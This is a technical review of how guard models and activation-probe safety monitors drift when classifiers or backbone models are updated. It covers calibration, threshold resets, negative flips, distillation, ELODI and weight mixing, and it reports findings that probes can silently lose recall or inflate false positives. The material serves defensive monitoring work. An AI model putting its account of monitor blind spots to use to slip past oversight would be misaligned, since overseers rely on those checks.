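Guard models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of these models on 12 benchmarks and measured their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On prompts, the models' average errors ranged from 14.4% to 28.5%, and several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Between versions 1 and 3 of Llama Guard, the average error fell from 28.5%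 to 16.1% on prompts but rose from 22.7% to 24.0% on responses.

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature. This changes the slope but not the intercept, and a temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, applied it to six general-purpose language models prompted to act as moderators, and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. None of their decisions changed, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of benign content, though with better-calibrated confidence. Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains, and none on prompts for Llama Guard 3. One likely reason is that they fitted each temperature on one small dataset and used it on all the others, whereas Hu fitted and tested on the same mix of benchmarks.

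Temperature scaling, like other changes of slope, changes decisions at any cut-off other than 0.5. With a temperature of 3, for example, only inputs that scored at least 0.9986 before scaling reach a cut-off of 0.9 afterwards. An update that improves probability calibration, as OpenAI's 2024 update did, is therefore a reason to reset the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also make a model that ranks prompts better look worse. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with existing ones. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 against 0.85. But with both thresholds at 0.5, Qwen3Guard's F1 was lower, at 0.69 against 0.78. A deployer who switched from LLaDA-Guard to Qwen3Guard and kept the threshold at 0.5 would get a lower F1, though a new threshold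 might recover the loss.

### A fixed scale, refitted at each release

If every deployer has to repeat the procedure after every update, many won't. Berlin proposes that the provider do it once per release, for all thresholds together, and convert the scores to a scale with a fixed meaning. On this scale, 1% of benign inputs reach 0.30, 0.1% reach 0.50, and 0.01% reach 0.70. A customer who blocks at 0.50 can keep that setting when the model changes.

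At each release, the provider scores a large benign set with the new version and sorts the scores. Each raw score's false-positive rate is roughly its rank from the top divided by the number of inputs. Berlin uses a small correction to this fraction, but its effect is much smaller than chance error. Software then joins these points into a curve, reads off the raw score for each of about 10,000 rates, and pairs it with the corresponding value on the fixed scale. The provider ships the resulting conversion table, which is less than 200 kilobytes, with the model.

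Between the fixed points, the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so each tenfold drop in the rate between 1% and 0.01% adds 0.20. Suppose 0.1% of benign inputs score at least 0.62 on the old version and at least 0.81 on the new one. The old table converts 0.62 to 0.50, and the new table does the same for 0.81, so the customer's threshold flags the same share of benign inputs before and after the update.

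The scale also makes different detectors comparable. A score of 0.50 is equally rare among benign inputs for a prompt injection detector and a data leak detector. A rule that combines them still needs its own measurement, because flagging an input when either detector reaches 0.50 could flag anywhere from 0.1% to 0.2% of benign inputs.

Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, using a public dataset of 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The detector was a logistic regression. He fitted the conversion on 59,706 legitimate transactions and tested it on 139,315 others. The last column of the table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) that samples of these sizes would produce by chance:

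| Score on the fixed scale | Intended rate | Measured rate | Error | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% | 49% |

The results are good, but partly by luck. At the 0.01% level, the test produced 13 false positives, against an expected 14, and Berlin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. A provider with the same amount of data should expect larger errors at strict thresholds. Berlin also writes that 24 legitimate transactions in the calibration set tied for the highest score. That would make any rate between zero and 0.04% impossible, which contradicts the 0.01% he reports for the same transactions.

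Using logistic regression as the detector also helped. Berlin picked it because the scores of an alternative, boosted decision trees, bunched together at a rate of about 0.1%, so the threshold could not be made stricter. Thresholds may be similarly hard to tighten for guard models that give most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

Nobody has published a comparison of two successive releases using this method. Berlin trained one detector once, and the demonstration on PyPI's *FPRCal* page, for the public version of the software, uses the same fraud data. The claim that 0.50 keeps its meaning after retraining therefore rests on argument alone. The argument is strong within limits, because sorting benign scores works for any model, provided there are few ties. But Berlin's test drew its calibration and test transactions from the same pool, so it couldn't show what happens when benign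 traffic changes between releases. It also couldn't show how many decisions an update would flip or how recall would change. Anyone with a large set of benign prompts could begin to test this by fitting the scale to Llama Guard 3 and 4 and comparing their decisions at 0.50.

### What a new threshold can't restore

Holding the false-positive rate steady can lower recall. On Llama 2, one of the language models tested, MTK had an average recall of 96.5% over 12 types of jailbreak, but only because it flagged far too many harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated it on real prompts, its false-positive rate on ToxicChat fell back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, and its average recall on Llama 2 fell to 57.0%.

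The loss of recall can fall almost entirely on one kind of attack. MTK on Llama 2 caught 11% of one type of jailbreak at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of that type at 7.6%. Its AUROC on that type was 0.942, so AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem. A deployer who resets a threshold should therefore measure recall again for each type of attack that matters to the product. Measuring a recall of about 75% to within five points takes 300 labelled harmful inputs per type. Berlin likewise treats recall as a separate release test, in which the provider compares versions at the same false-positive rate.

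A provider's reset also holds only for traffic like the provider's own. Like the health-information service in the earlier example, a company that teaches computer security could have one in 20 of its benign prompts blocked even though the provider's overall rate meets its 0.1% target.

That company can repeat the procedure on its own prompts if the provider gives it scores and not just labels. With 1,000 benign prompts a day, it would need 64 days to collect enough for a 0.1% target rate, but less than a week for a 1% rate. Small deployers may have to accept a higher target rate or less certainty about meeting it. Benign traffic also changes between releases, so a threshold that was right in March may be wrong by June even if the model is the same.

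Resetting the threshold keeps the number of false positives steady, but the prompts that cause them change. Of 1,000 false positives a day, for example, 700 could be on prompts that the old version passed. Similarly, the lower statin cut-off brought the number of recommendations close to its old level, but not for the same people. To avoid these flips without giving up recall, the provider has to change how the new version ranks prompts, which means training it differently.

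## Training a new version to keep the old one's correct decisions

To reduce negative flips without giving up recall, a provider can train the new version to agree with the old one where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues at Amazon proposed this for image classifiers in 2020 and called it positive-congruent training. The term covers any training method that aims to lower the error rate and the negative flip rate together. An exact copy of the old model would have no negative flips, but it would repeat all of the old model's errors.

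### Focal distillation

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Distillation adds a penalty for departing from another model's outputs. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, makes the penalty larger on training examples that the old model classified correctly:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × (α + β × c) × D

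Here c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't. D is the distance between the two models' outputs. The distance that worked best was half the squared difference between their logits, the raw scores a model gives each class before converting them to probabilities. α is the base weight for every example, β is the extra weight for those the old model got right, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

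Yan and colleagues used λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 5. Suppose that for one prompt, the old model's logits are 2 for "unsafe" and −1 for "safe", and the new model's are 1 and 0. Then D = (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. The penalty is 6 if the prompt really is unsafe and 1 if it is safe.

They tested the method on ResNet-18, the small image classifier they had trained twice, as described earlier, using data from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The old model's error rate was 30.24% in every row except the last, where both versions are ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are averaged) and the old version's error rate was 26.07%. The positive flip rates can be calculated from the other figures.

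| Method | New error rate | Negative flip rate | Positive flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Ordinary distillation (β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensembles of 16 models | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

Focal distillation prevented nearly two-thirds of the negative flips and raised the error rate by only 0.2 points. But it also prevented a similar share of the positive flips. The second model corrected 7% of the first one's errors, compared with 21% without focal distillation. The method mostly made the second model change fewer of the first one's decisions, whether right or wrong. This did little harm here because the two models had the same design and data, so there was nothing to gain from the update.

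The weights have to be chosen carefully. When Yan and colleagues applied the penalty only to examples the old model had got right (α = 0, β = 1), the negative flip rate was still 5.25%. They explain that the new model has to be trained on the old one's behaviour on all the examples to reproduce it. With β = 20, the result was worse than with no treatment, with a negative flip rate of 6.94% and an error rate of 33.55%.

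### Ensembles and ELODI

Ensembles reduce flips without reference to the old model. *ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains that each training run adds random variation to a model's logits. If the variance for one run is σ², the variance for the average of m independent runs is σ²/m. Two ensembles of the same design therefore give more similar logits than two single models do.

Suppose a guard model's score for a harmful prompt is, on average over many training runs, 1 unit above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. A single run misses the prompt 16% of the time, so replacing one run with another causes a negative flip 13% of the time. For an ensemble of eight runs, the standard deviation is 0.35, and the chance of a negative flip is 0.2%. Ensembling also makes decisions more stable for a prompt that scores 1 unit below the threshold on average, but the old and new ensembles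 both nearly always miss it.

Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 and found that the differences between random ensembles shrank about as much as the formula predicts. If the two versions have different designs, their average logits also differ, so some flips remain no matter how large the ensembles are.

Running eight models on every prompt costs eight times as much as running one. ELODI, short for Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition, avoids this cost in four steps:

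1. Train eight copies of the new model with different random seeds.
2. Average their logits for each training example.
3. Train one more model with the usual loss plus a penalty for departing from those averages.
4. Release that model and discard the eight copies.

The table shows an upgrade from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, again with positive flip rates calculated from the other columns:

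| Method | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate | Positive flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.24% | 24.66% | 4.30% | 9.88% |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.82% |
| Ensembles of 8 models | 26.34% | 22.44% | 1.95% | 5.85% |
| ELODI | 30.95% | 23.10% | 2.11% | 9.96% |

ELODI halved the negative flips and still corrected as many old errors as ordinary training did, whereas focal distillation lost almost a third of the corrections. This is probably because ELODI's penalty uses copies of the new model as its reference, so it doesn't encourage the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes.

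The ELODI figures assume that the provider also trained the old version with ELODI. For the first update from an ordinary model, Zhao and colleagues added a second penalty for departing from the old model and got a negative flip rate of about 2.5%. Later updates don't need this penalty. In a chain of three ELODI models, the rate between any two was 2.0% to 2.3%, compared with 3.9% to 4.4% for ordinary models. Deployers who skip a release would therefore benefit too.

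ELODI also worked on text. When Zhao and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, twice to sort news articles into four topics, ELODI cut the negative flip rate from 0.93% to 0.29% with no loss of accuracy. The main drawback is that the provider has to train nine models instead of one, which takes little compute for a probe but a lot for a guard model with billions of parameters.

### Mixing the weights of two versions

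A cheaper method for text classifiers is to average the two versions' weights. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, calculate each weight of the released model as:

released weight = w × old weight + (1 − w) × new weight

The provider has to start training the new version from the old version's weights. If it starts from the original pretrained model instead, the two versions' weights end up too far apart, and most mixtures of them perform badly. The versions also need the same design, so Meta couldn't have used this method to move from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4, which has a different base model.

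Schumann and colleagues tested the method with RoBERTa, another small language model, on requests to a virtual assistant, questions to a bank and news articles. Each update added more examples of the existing classes. The table gives accuracy, followed by the negative flip rate:

| Data | Trained from the pretrained model | Trained from the old version | Mixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests | 83.4%, 3.3% | 83.2%, 2.8% | 83.4%, 1.4% |
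| Banking questions | 86.2%, 3.0% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 85.5%, 0.8% |
| News articles | 88.0%, 3.4% | 88.3%, 2.4% | 88.0%, 1.5% |

Starting from the old version removed up to almost half of the flips with no added overhead. Mixing the weights removed more, although accuracy on the banking questions fell by 0.7 points. Distillation from the old model gave similar results, with negative flip rates of 1.5% to 1.7%. Mixing is more practical because the provider chooses w after training, so if deployers complain about regressions, it can move the classifier closer to the old version without retraining.

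### Old mistakes and new harms

The main objection to keeping a new version close to the old one is that it keeps the old one's mistakes and learns about new harms more slowly. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can "solidify" harmful predictions. The positive flip rates above support the objection for focal distillation, but not for ELODI. The problem could be worse for a safety classifier, because developers often update one in response to an attack that the old version labels safe.

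*Regression-Free Model Updates for Spoken Language Understanding* (Caciolai, Weber and colleagues, 2023), from Amazon's Alexa team, provides the most direct evidence on slower learning. The team retrained a classifier of spoken requests over five releases, adding more examples of a new category each time. Focal distillation reduced negative flips without lowering overall accuracy, but the classifier was less accurate on the new category than an ordinarily retrained one. The team describes this as an initial delay but also writes that the gap "remains fixed over time", so the classifier didn't catch up. Starting each version from the previous one's weights helped both methods, especially focal distillation. With a much smaller language model, focal distillation did more harm than good.

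A lag like this would be a minor nuisance in a voice assistant, but in a guardrail it would give attackers more time to use a new jailbreak. The penalty could also be harder to apply correctly in a guardrail. When the new category first appeared, Caciolai and colleagues switched the penalty off for its examples, because the old model had no output for that category. A safe/unsafe classifier always has an output, which may well be a confident "safe" for a new jailbreak, so the provider would have to deliberately exclude examples of the new attack from the penalty.

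Mixing old and new weights does not always help when classes are added. When Schumann and colleagues added 13 kinds of request to an assistant that already recognised 47, the negative flip rate was 1.4% with mixing and 3.2% with ordinary retraining, though mixing lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. When they added a fourth topic to a news classifier, mixing gave no benefit (3.6%, against 3.5% for ordinary retraining). A safety classifier with a short list of harms may be more like the news classifier. If the old weights made up much more than half of the mixture, accuracy on the new classes quickly fell towards zero.

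Zhao and colleagues expanded an ImageNet classifier from 500 classes to 1,000. Focal distillation raised the new model's error rate from 24.7% to 40.0%, while with ELODI it was 23.1%. However, focal distillation's effect on the error rate depends heavily on the set-up. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in which one form of focal distillation left the error rate at 26.0%, slightly lower than with no treatment.

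Their own method, first released in November 2025, is designed for updates that add classes. During training, it adds a fixed bonus to the logits of the new classes, so the model must separate the old classes by a wider margin to get them right. The bonus is removed after training, so borderline inputs tend to go to the old classes. To limit the harm to the new classes, the method adds two focal distillation penalties, one based on the old model and one on a separate model trained normally on all the classes.

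The table gives results for ResNet-18. The error rates for new classes can be calculated from the published rates because the old and new classes have equal numbers of test images.

| Method | Negative flip rate | Error rate, old classes | Error rate, new classes | Error rate, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 9.2% | 28.4% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Focal distillation | 8.1% | 27.7% | 37.7% | 32.7% |
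| ELODI | 7.6% | 27.3% | 37.0% | 32.1% |
| Margin-preserving training | 6.1% | 24.7% | 40.8% | 32.8% |

Margin-preserving training had the fewest negative flips, but its error rate on the new classes was 3.5 points higher, an increase not visible in the overall error rate. In a safety classifier, those extra errors could be missed examples of the harm that prompted the update. When the new version was the larger ResNet-50, negative flips fell from 6.1% to 3.8%, and the error rate on the new classes rose by only 0.2 points. A provider that is also moving to a stronger model may therefore be able to protect old decisions with fewer added errors on the new classes.

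A change of policy is harder, because some of the old decisions are supposed to change. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained two language models to follow a new rule that science and technology news be filed under business. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of these articles filed under business by 83 percentage points, but it also changed 22% of one model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions and 31% of the other's.

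Focal distillation at its normal strength reduced these side effects to about 4.5% and 7.5%. At ten times that strength it almost erased the new rule, leaving a change of 2 points in one model and none in the other. Moving the weights three-quarters of the way back to the old version left only 36 to 45 points of the intended change. Usama and Qadir attribute the focal distillation result to the method's penalty on the training examples, which are the inputs where the new model is meant to differ from the old one.

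Applying the penalty to unlabelled prompts resembling the model's ordinary traffic, a method called anchoring, gave better results. The models learned the new rule fully, and side effects fell to 1.6% and 2.7% in the two models. Some of that improvement came from correcting a preference for a particular answer letter, which the models had learned because of a quirk of the test. When the answers were shuffled, anchoring still reduced side effects from 7.9% to 1.8% in one model and from 11.4% to 2.8% in the other.

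Anchoring looks well suited to guard models, whose verdict is often a single word, much like an answer letter. However, it preserves the old model's wrong decisions as well as its correct ones. It can also remove incidental gains. When Usama and Qadir trained a model on medical questions, its accuracy on other subjects also rose by 1.1 points, and they report that anchoring removes such gains. A provider would also need to keep prompts that resemble the new attack out of the unlabelled set, because anchoring on them would train the new version to let them through.

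Labelling errors are another way to preserve mistakes. If a label is wrong in the same way as the old model, focal distillation treats the mistake as a correct decision and gives it six times the base weight. Caciolai and colleagues tested this by randomly changing some of the labels, and concluded that the method is robust. Their results on public data only partly support that:

| Labels changed | Negative flips, broad topic | Negative flips, specific request |
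|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% → 1.1% | 2.5% → 1.9% |
| 20% | 2.5% → 2.0% | 4.2% → 4.4% |
| 40% | 5.9% → 1.3% | 4.2% → 5.2% |
| 60% | 3.5% → 1.3% | 4.1% → 5.4% |

Each cell compares ordinary retraining with focal distillation. For specific requests, focal distillation made flips more common at every level of noise and lowered accuracy, by four points at 20% noise. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the share of correct labels, so the test labels were probably noisy too, which makes the flip rates hard to interpret. Random errors are also a milder test than the errors of human reviewers, who tend to repeat the same mistakes, for example on slang they don't know. An old classifier trained on their labels will have learned those mistakes.

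A provider can avoid much of this by leaving the old classifier in place and adding to it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes this approach for a question-answering model. The only change is that the model can decline to answer, with a threshold based on how many correct answers it would lose on held-out data. Similarly, a provider could run a small detector for a new attack alongside the old guardrail and block whatever either one flags. The guardrail would still catch every harmful prompt it caught before, so the only negative flips would be new false positives, which the detector's threshold controls. However, the provider would have to run a second model, and the old guardrail's false positives would remain.

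### A first test on a safety classifier

No one seems to have published a test of focal distillation, ELODI, weight mixing or margin-preserving training on a safety classifier. In the closest study, Usama and Qadir checked whether two chatbots still refused 720 unsafe prompts after medical training. The training changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the decisions, while rerunning the unchanged model changed 0.3% to 1.0%. Anchoring made no measurable difference. But the study tested chatbot refusals and used multiple-choice questions as anchoring prompts, so it is weak evidence about a guard model anchored on its own traffic.

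A useful first test would start with a guard model trained on data that excludes one kind of attack, then update it with data that includes that attack. Researchers would compare ordinary retraining, retraining from the old weights, and each of the methods above. They would first set each version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on a separate set of benign prompts. Otherwise, they would also count flips that a new threshold could have prevented.

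They would then measure four things:

- negative flips on harmful prompts (new misses)
- negative flips on benign prompts (new false positives)
- positive flips
- recall on the new attack

Misses and false positives should be counted separately. If most of the training prompts are benign and the old version classified most of them correctly, focal distillation's extra weight will mainly protect decisions on benign prompts. It could then reduce the overall negative flip rate while doing little to preserve recall. Passing should also require adequate recall on the new attack, because the update is meant to catch that attack and a method could keep old decisions stable by missing it.

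The test wouldn't need to be very large. Going by Gomez and colleagues' toxicity classifiers, retraining alone could cause a negative flip rate of about 4% on difficult texts. If a method cut that rate to 2% on 2,000 harmful prompts that the old version catches, the new version would miss 40 of them instead of 80, a difference too large to be chance. The researchers should repeat each method with several seeds and over at least three successive updates, because a small lag in learning new attacks could grow each time.

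Developers should also retry attacks that failed against the old version. Angioni, Pintor and Biggio found in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2025) that an update can make a model more robust overall and still let through some attacks that previously failed.

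## Monitors that read another model's internal states

When a company upgrades its chatbot, any probe that uses the chatbot's activations starts getting its inputs from a different model, so it can make new mistakes even though nobody has changed the probe or its threshold.

### How a new backbone changes a probe's scores

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum:

score = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations at one layer, each rescaled by its mean and standard deviation on the probe's training prompts. The probe's weights are w, and b is a constant. If a new backbone changes a prompt's rescaled activations by Δ, the score changes by w · Δ.

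Suppose a probe uses only two activations, with weights of 2 and 1. An update that raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 2 leaves the score unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. An update that raises both by 0.5 adds 1.5 to the score, although the activations moved less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) makes the general point that movement perpendicular to the weights doesn't affect the score.

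A layer has thousands of activations, so nearly all of an update's effect on them can be perpendicular to the probe's weights. Only the small remainder changes the probe's output. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. At the layer their probe used, the average activations of benign prompts moved by 51 units, where a unit is the standard deviation of an individual activation. About 4% of that movement, or 2 units, was along the probe's weights, in the "harmful" direction. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved the activations by 29 units, almost none of it along the weights. At the worst layer for each, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after Alpaca.

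If benign and harmful prompts move equally far along the weights, every score shifts by the same amount and only the threshold needs correcting. If they move by different amounts, the ranking of prompts by score can also get worse.

The new backbone usually still contains the information the probe needs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that after fine-tuning, the concepts in a model's activations remain relevant but are distributed differently. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that newly trained probes had lower error rates on instruction-tuned models than on their base versions. A frozen probe therefore fails because it was fitted to the old activations, not because the new model has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless.

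### Updates that damage the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often a frozen probe's AUROC falls after a model update. The study used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four monitors, which detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained each monitor at six layers, five times per layer, then applied it unchanged after up to 12 kinds of update.

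Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The others were fine-tunes using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. A developer can keep the added weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA does the same training on a quantized model. In the table, a large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05:

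| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

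Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve a model's behavior, and it seems to preserve most of the activations as well.

The fine-tuning result is less certain than it looks from the number of cases. The 720 LoRA cases come from only six fine-tunes, three for each of two models, with each fine-tune counted once for every combination of monitor, layer and probe training run. The merged cases reuse the same six fine-tunes. The contrast with quantization is too large to be an accident, but another set of fine-tunes could easily produce a rate well above or below 43%.

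Large drops were also much more common for some monitors than for others. The monitor for personal information had them in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that monitor used. But training on refusals did little harm to the refusal monitor, so a deployer can't assume that a fine-tune will only affect monitors for the behaviour it targets.

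A small fall in AUROC can also hide a large loss of recall. The high-stakes monitor's AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 points. The recall figure is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% rate allowed only one or two false positives.

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Training them requires labelled prompts, so Duan also tried realignment, which needs none. The deployer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both backbones and fits a map, A, that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe then scores A × (new activations). To fit the map, the deployer needs the old backbone or stored activations from it.

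Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. The monitor didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Duan counted a monitor as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. This is a low bar, since a monitor that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass by recovering to 0.71. The actual recoveries were much better. The privacy monitor returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness monitor returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the monitors worse, so the gain came from matching the two models' activations.

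### Updates that leave the ranking alone and break the threshold

Duan didn't measure the false-positive rate at the threshold a deployer would already have in place. Shire and Kim did. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old backbone, replaced the backbone, and counted again. They had 18 cases from 16 updates between public models, in two phases:

| | First phase | Second phase |
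|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from a base model to its chat version, one between base models | Four new releases of chat models, five steps in training one |
| Input | Raw prompt | Chat format, except for one base model |
| Benign prompts used to set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| False-positive rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| False-positive rate at least halved | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

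The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model with its chat version. Recall also rose, from 40% to 79%, because scores went up for harmful prompts too.

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old level, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Users would have noticed only fewer mistaken refusals, even though the guardrail missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts instead of about a quarter.

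AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases, and no case met Duan's criteria for a monitor that needs repair. A deployer who checked only AUROC would have approved all 16 updates.

The two phases can't show which kind of update is more dangerous. They differ in the updates, the input format and most of the prompts, and any of these could explain why the first phase had more failures. Shire and Kim chose the second phase's updates by a rule they had written down in advance, but no such rule survives for the first. The first phase is also less realistic. A company would rarely monitor a chat model with a probe fitted to a base model, and wouldn't normally send the chat model raw prompts without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

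The four new releases of chat models are closest to what a deployer would face. One more than doubled the false-positive rate, one cut it by about 95%, and two changed it by less than a fifth. The direction of the change also depends on how the probe is built. These probes averaged the activations over all the words in the user's message. When Shire and Kim used only the last position in the formatted prompt, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 halved the false-positive rate instead of doubling it. They also reselected the layer and the training settings for that test, so the change in position may not fully explain the difference. A deployer can't tell from the type of update whether a guardrail will become too strict or too lenient.

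An acceptable overall false-positive rate can hide a problem with one kind of prompt. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from the safe part of XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

Tsatsos found something similar in a study that is more optimistic about reusing probes. The study applied probes trained on four base models to two successors of each, a chat version and a version trained on the output of a reasoning model. In each successor, the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In a simple model of the activations, a 30-degree turn would leave the probe with 87% of the separation between the two groups (the cosine of 30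 degrees), which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.89. The actual drops were smaller partly because some of the turning was perpendicular to the probe's weights.

Tsatsos therefore concludes that the probes can be reused. On another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, however, the probes at their default threshold wrongly flagged 29% to 42% with their original backbones and 38% to 68% with the reasoning versions. The paper recommends recalibrating thresholds on each new dataset, and these results suggest doing so for each new backbone too.

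### Estimating the new false-positive rate without labels

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Their two-moment model takes each benign prompt's old score and moves it in line with the change in both:

modelled new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The old scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the new ones μ₁ and σ₁. The modelled false-positive rate is the share of modelled scores at or above the threshold T.

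In the earlier example, benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If a new backbone raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, a benign prompt that scored 1.7 now scores 0.5 + 1.7 × 1.2 = 2.54 and becomes a false positive. The same threshold now flags every benign prompt whose old score was at least (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.525.

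In the second phase, Shire and Kim tested the model at up to seven layers per update, 63 cases in all. It came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them, but many of those rates had barely moved and so were easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that close in 17. A model that included the change in the mean but not the spread was that close in only 9, so a deployer who corrects only for the average shift will often still have the wrong threshold.

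The model uses new scores from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it explains, so it isn't a forecast. The warning check that Shire and Kim built on it uses a separate set, the stored benign prompts that originally set the threshold. The deployer scores them with the new backbone and calculates:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The top line is the false-positive rate that a normal distribution with the new mean and spread would give, and the bottom line is the same for the old ones. In the example, the threshold used to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and is now 1.525 above it:

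G = 6.4% / 0.99% = 6.4

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. It would do so in this example because the false-positive rate has risen more than sixfold. The shift in the mean alone would have increased the rate to 3.4%.

Shire and Kim tested how often the check was right by applying it to probes at every layer they had examined in the first phase, 156 cases in all. On average, about 103 of these were damaged, meaning that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The table compares the check with other ways of deciding whether a probe needs attention. The AUROC rule flags a probe if its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70.

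| Method | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule caught two damaged cases and missed about 101. The general test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, caught the most but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged cases, because scores can change a good deal without many crossing the threshold.

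Counting the stored prompts that reach the threshold worked about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. The formula helps when the deployer has few prompts. With 200 prompts and a 1% false positive rate, a count would rest on about two prompts, while the formula uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200 scores. The formula did better than counting at that size in Shire and Kim's tests. But it assumes the scores are roughly normal, so counting is the better choice for a deployer with thousands of stored prompts.

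Comparing the backbones themselves is less useful. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard measure of activation similarity, where 1 means identical, yet the base model's probe produced about three times as many false positives after the update.

Methods that use only benign prompts cannot measure recall. In one experiment, a deliberately altered update made a probe miss more harmful prompts in one category, and neither G nor the AUROC rule raised an alarm. A small private set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the loss. Deployers should keep such a set if they can.

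### Choosing between realignment and a new threshold

Duan recommends realignment as the first repair, while Shire and Kim recommend resetting the threshold. Their recommendations differ because they were repairing different faults. Many of Duan's monitors had lost some of their ability to rank prompts, which changing the threshold cannot restore. Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well, so realignment had little to fix.

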